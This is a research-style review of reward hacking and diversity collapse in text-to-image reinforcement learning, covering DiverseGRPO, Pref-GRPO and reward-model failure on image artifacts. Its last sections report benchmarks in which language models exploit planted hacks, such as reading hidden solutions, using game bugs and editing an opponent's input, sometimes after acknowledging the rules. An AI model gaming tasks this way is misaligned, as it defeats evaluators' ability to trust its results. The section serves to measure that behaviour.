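Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the collapse with an equation. If $w_k$ is the share of pictures of kind $k$ and $\bar r_k$ their average reward, then

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

The log of the ratio between two kinds' shares therefore grows at a rate of $\bar r_i-\bar r_j$. A small difference in a learned score can eventually eliminate the lower-scoring kind. Kinds with exactly equal rewards keep their ratio, so the equation can't explain cases where that ratio drifts. It also omits the KL penalty, which would make the shares settle at the tilted mixture.

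DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures for each prompt into clusters by DreamSim distance and gives each picture a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n_k$ is the size of its cluster. With 16 pictures in clusters of 14 and two, the bonuses are 1.07 and 2.83. The method multiplies the bonus by 0.7 and adds it to the preference score, so each picture in the smaller cluster gains 1.2 more than each one in the larger cluster. The average PickScore after training was only 0.88, so if the method uses the raw score, this gap would probably outweigh any difference in preference.

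DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides by the variance of the noise, which is largest there. They remove the division and penalize only the first four steps. This reasoning concerns the generator and its noise, so it should also apply when the reward is file size.

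The table shows the average DreamSim distance between pictures, where higher is more varied:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 |

The gains are 14% to 19%. DiverseGRPO's average PickScore was about the same as Flow-GRPO's, and its ImageReward score was 1.5% to 3.4% higher. But DreamSim also determines the clusters, which favours DiverseGRPO. The Flow-GRPO runs also had no KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues left out because it slowed the improvement in quality. A run with the penalty would have been a harder test, since the penalty is the standard way to preserve variety.

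An experimenter can test a new reward on a small scale with ten prompts that each have several good kinds of answer. They can sort a few hundred pictures by kind before and after a short run, then compare each kind's share with its share in the reweighted reference pictures.

### Normalization faults

GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, so it can treat a tiny difference as a large one, whatever the reward. This should do more harm with a learned reward, where a tiny gap may be mostly noise, than with file size, where a gap of 10 bytes is at least a real difference.

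Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pref-GRPO* by keeping the same reward model but changing how training used its scores. They scored eight pictures per prompt with UnifiedReward, then replaced each score with the picture's win rate, the share of the other seven pictures it beat. They also tried a separate judge that compares pictures in pairs. In the table, UniGenBench is their own test of whether pictures match detailed prompts. The last three columns are learned quality scores that none of the runs used as rewards.

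| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval, % | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

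Training on UnifiedReward scores made pictures unnaturally dark, and switching to win rates computed from the same scores greatly reduced the darkening. So the way GRPO used the scores caused part of it. But the switch improved benchmark results only slightly, and most of the improvement in the last row came from the better judge.

Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the wider spread of win rates. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalization gives every group a standard deviation of 1 whether it starts from scores or win rates. Win rates also limit outliers, which may account for some of the benefit. If one picture scores well above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.65 with raw scores but 1.53 with win rates.

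The pictures in the HPSv2 row were oversaturated and matched their prompts less well than before, yet all three learned quality scores rose. An experimenter whose only off-target measures were other preference rewards would have recorded an improvement.

To check a new reward for this fault, the experimenter can resave each picture at a slightly different JPEG quality and rescore it. If the score changes by about as much as scores usually vary within a group, the advantages are largely noise. Putting several rewards on the same scale, as GDPO does, won't remove that noise.

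### The peak in true quality

With a preference reward, quality often rises before it falls. With file size, it may fall from the start. The covariance rule explains the difference. If the score has a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, and quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, tilting changes average quality by $\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}$. Suppose that optimization also does damage in proportion to the KL, at a rate $c$, for reasons that the correlation doesn't capture. The total change is

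$$\Delta Q=\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}-cK,$$

which peaks at

$$K^*=\frac{\rho^2\sigma_q^2}{2c^2},\qquad \Delta Q^*=\frac{\rho^2\sigma_q^2}{2c}.$$

The damage term is an assumption, but it gives the same shape as the best-of-n gold curve fitted in 2022. With $\sigma_q=1$ and $c=0.2$, the peak depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation with quality | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
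| 0.5 | 3.1 nats | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 nats | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

File size has almost no correlation with quality, so the rise is too small to see and the plot shows only damage. An experimenter who generalized from that plot would wrongly conclude that optimization does harm from the first step.

A learned reward can behave in nearly the same way. Ba and colleagues measured how often four learned scores agreed with people about which of two pictures was better. CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, agreed 60.3% of the time, and HPS agreed 72.9% of the time. If a score and quality as people judge it are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, they agree on a pair with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so these rates correspond to correlations of about 0.32 and 0.66. If the damage rate were the same, quality would peak at about a quarter as much KL under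 CLIP as under HPS.

They then trained an image model on CLIP alone. The table shows the percentage change in CLIP and in two learned preference scores:

| Steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | +3.40 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 300 | +6.56 | −2.58 | −1.00 |
| 400 | +7.27 | −2.78 | −4.38 |

Neither preference score rose at any checkpoint. Either score could have risen slightly and fallen again between checkpoints, and neither HPS nor HP is a human judgement, but the result looks much more like a file-size run than a typical preference run.

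With rewards that predict preferences better, picture quality does peak during training. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore and, separately, on a reward model fitted to about 5 million human votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell.

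Whether training produces a gain also depends on the starting model. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images, on HPS. On WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, the 1-billion-parameter model improved from 0.278 to 0.359. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.469 to 0.451. Its aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The smaller model probably had more of the faults that HPS penalizes. The larger one may have peaked earlier in training, but comparing two checkpoints can't show whether it did.

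An experimenter shouldn't use file size to predict whether there will be a peak or where it will be. It is better to save several early checkpoints from a short run on the preference reward and ask people to compare pictures from those checkpoints with the original model's.

### Different rewards, different exploits

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards and examined the images it generated. HPS led to oversaturated colours. The two rewards for matching the prompt, one based on the object detector Grounding DINO and the other on a vision-language model called ORM, led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. The fourth reward, which combined HPS with Grounding DINO, made training steadier, but the colours were still oversaturated.

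Other learned rewards have other weaknesses. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to dark pictures. Ban and colleagues found garbled text that nobody had requested, and photorealism in pictures that should have been cartoons. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which scores each requirement in a prompt separately, gives an example in which training on HPSv3 produced an attractive picture that broke specific requirements. None of these exploits resembles the smooth animals that file size produces, and nobody could have predicted any of them from a file-size experiment.

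Hong and colleagues do report one problem under all four rewards. Pictures had distorted objects, duplicated limbs and bodies that merged into each other. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with such artifacts and one without, and recorded how often each reward gave the clean picture the higher score, counting a tie as half:

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
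|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

HPS did no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor usually gave the flawed picture a higher score. These rewards therefore do little to discourage artifacts.

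That doesn't prove training caused the artifacts. For the smaller Janus-Pro, the WISE realism score rose under all four rewards, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. Many of the artifacts may be faults of the original model that training failed to remove. A random-reward run would help separate those faults from the effects of training.

The general finding that a model can get worse in whatever the score leaves out also applies to human-preference rewards, but the particular exploit doesn't. The pairs suggest a useful test, in which an experimenter makes pictures that differ in a single flaw, such as an extra limb or garbled writing, and scores them before any training. If the reward doesn't score the flawed picture lower, training could introduce that flaw without penalty.

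### Stopping points

Wang and colleagues report that FLUX.1-dev collapsed after about 160 steps of training on HPSv2. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, Janus-Pro collapsed shortly after step 1,200 of training on HPS. Because the limits differ this much between two models trained on closely related rewards, a step limit found by training on file size has little value for either.

Measuring the limit in KL instead of steps helps only a little. In the formula for the peak, $K^*$ depends on the square of the correlation and on the rate of damage, and both change with the reward and the starting model. Halving the correlation divides $K^*$ by four.

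One limit may not suit all the prompts in a single run. Ba and colleagues argue that early stopping avoids the worst damage without removing the cause, which is that prompts have different reward ceilings while training aims at one global target. Their loss subtracts the reward from a constant target, and a constant has no effect on the gradient, so changing the target alone wouldn't change the training. The concern is still reasonable, because training keeps pushing on a prompt after its pictures have reached their realistic best, and GRPO can make that push stronger by dividing by a shrinking spread of rewards.

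A rule for choosing a checkpoint can carry over to a human-preference reward, and an experimenter can try it out first with file size as the reward. For the preference reward, people have to judge the pictures again, preferably with separate results for easy and difficult prompts.

### Remedies for reward-model uncertainty

Ensembles, which average several reward models, and pessimistic methods both counter errors in the reward. File size is an exact score with no such errors, so in a file-size experiment these methods can only slow the optimization and look useless.

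A reward model trained on the program's labels does make errors, but the experiment can then mislead in the other direction. Suppose $m$ reward models make errors with the same variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\kappa$. The error variance of their average is

$$s^2\left(\kappa+\frac{1-\kappa}{m}\right).$$

Averaging five reward models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Reward models that differ mainly in their random starting points and samples of clean labels may have fairly independent errors. Models trained on human preferences may make the same mistakes, so an ensemble of them can be confident and wrong. The scores on the 202 artifact pairs suggest this happens, since several rewards failed on the same kind of flaw.

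Combining rewards that measure different things can help. Training the larger Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together raised its WISE score from 0.469 to 0.516, whereas HPS alone lowered the score and Grounding DINO alone left it unchanged. The gain came from adding information about the objects in the picture rather than from averaging out noise.

Some of the most successful remedies target a known flaw. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example pictures to tune a vision-language model's instructions for detecting artifacts. Adding this detector to the HPS reward raised the larger model's realism from 0.47 to 0.66, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In Ban and colleagues' method, a picture loses any positive preference reward when a detector finds an exploit. Avoiding the exploit adds no reward, so training gives the model no incentive to optimize for the detector itself.

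A recipe that included the vetoes and rewards for following the prompt raised FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,202 points on Arena, a leaderboard based on blind user votes. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence than another learned score, although the reward model had been trained on earlier votes from the same platform. A file-size experiment would not have shown that any of this would help.

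To decide whether an ensemble is worth trying, the experimenter can collect a few hundred human comparisons and check how often the reward models are wrong about the same pairs.

### The verdicts

| Finding | Property that produces it | Present in preference rewards? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward grows with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ | scores spread roughly like a bell curve | usually, with a different spread for each prompt | carries over, for reward but not quality |
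| Rare, equally good outputs disappear | the model trains on its own samples, and the score ignores variety | yes, with small score differences as a further cause | carries over, possibly worse |
| Normalization magnifies trivial differences | GRPO divides by the group's spread | yes, with noise in the scores | carries over, probably worse |
| Quality peaks at a certain KL, or never rises | the score's correlation with quality | differs between rewards and starting models | misleads |
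| Training produces a particular exploit | what the score leaves out or measures wrongly | differs between rewards | misleads |
| Stopping at a certain point is safe | the correlation and the rate of damage | differs between rewards, models and prompts | misleads |
| Ensembles and pessimism help, or don't | the size and independence of reward errors | errors exist, and reward models may share them | misleads |

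The verdicts are predictions for a new reward, and a test meant to check them can overturn them. For example, a preference reward that compares whole sets of pictures could reward variety, in which case the second row would no longer apply.

### Planted exploits in text games

Exploits also fail to carry over in text games, not just in pictures. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games with planted exploits. Each game gives a language model access to a simulated file system. In some single-player games, a hidden file contains the solution or the game's source code contains a bug. In one version of the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the model add text to what the opponent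 sees.

A program records each use of an exploit, so detection doesn't depend on a human reader or a second language model. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, giving each one five runs of three consecutive games in every environment. The table shows how often five of them used each exploit at least once in a run:

| Model | Reads the solution | Uses the bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's input |
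|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Average of all 12 | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% |

Across the 12 models, the correlation between reading the solution and using the bug is 0.01. Each model's rate of using the bug comes from only 25 runs, so noise may hide a modest relationship. But GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions far more often than o3 did, and read the solution less often, so a test with only one kind of exploit could easily rank them in the wrong order.

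The same problem appears between benchmarks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted solutions and hidden tests in 89 programming tasks. They ran four models on both these tasks and ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass the tests is to violate the task's specification. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used exploits most often on the planted tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, since a program that watches for planted exploits can't detect any others.

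Both projects only evaluate finished models, so they show that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another, but not how optimization produces an exploit. Roth and colleagues suggest using the games for training in future work. That training would be closer to a programmatic-objective experiment, because the program could track both the game score and the use of each exploit from the first update.

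Even exact detection can't establish whether a model that read the solution meant to cheat or was only exploring. TextArena's instructions tell models to follow the rules of the game but don't forbid them to open files. Roth and colleagues think most cases are deliberate, since models that used an exploit once nearly always used it again, and some acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them.

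### Isolating causes and choosing methods

The strongest argument for simple testbeds is that they can remove a suspected cause completely. Language models lose variety even on puzzles where a program gives every correct answer the same score. Biases in reward models, which Chen and colleagues suspect are a main cause of lost variety, therefore can't be the only cause. An experiment with HPS-v2.1 alone couldn't have shown this, because nobody can remove all the bias from a learned reward.

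Using the same testbed to choose between methods is risky because it amounts to best-of-n selection with the testbed as a proxy. Suppose the results of 20 methods on file size have a correlation of 0.3 with their results on a preference reward. The best of the 20 on file size is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on file size, but only $0.3\times1.87=0.56$ standard deviations above the mean on the preference reward. If the correlation is zero, the winner is on average no better on the preference reward than a method chosen at random.

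File size also has no usable gradient, so an experimenter can't use it to test methods that follow the reward's gradient, even though those methods work with many learned image rewards. Puzzles favor methods such as inverse probability scaling, because a program can list every kind of correct answer. For images, DiverseGRPO has to estimate the kinds from a learned measure of similarity, and a method that does very well with perfect categories may do much worse with these estimates.

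A sensible compromise is to use the testbed to find causes and discard methods with an obvious fault, then compare the remaining ones on at least two different preference rewards. That comparison should also include methods, such as ensembles, that lost on file size because its scores are exact. People should judge the final pictures.
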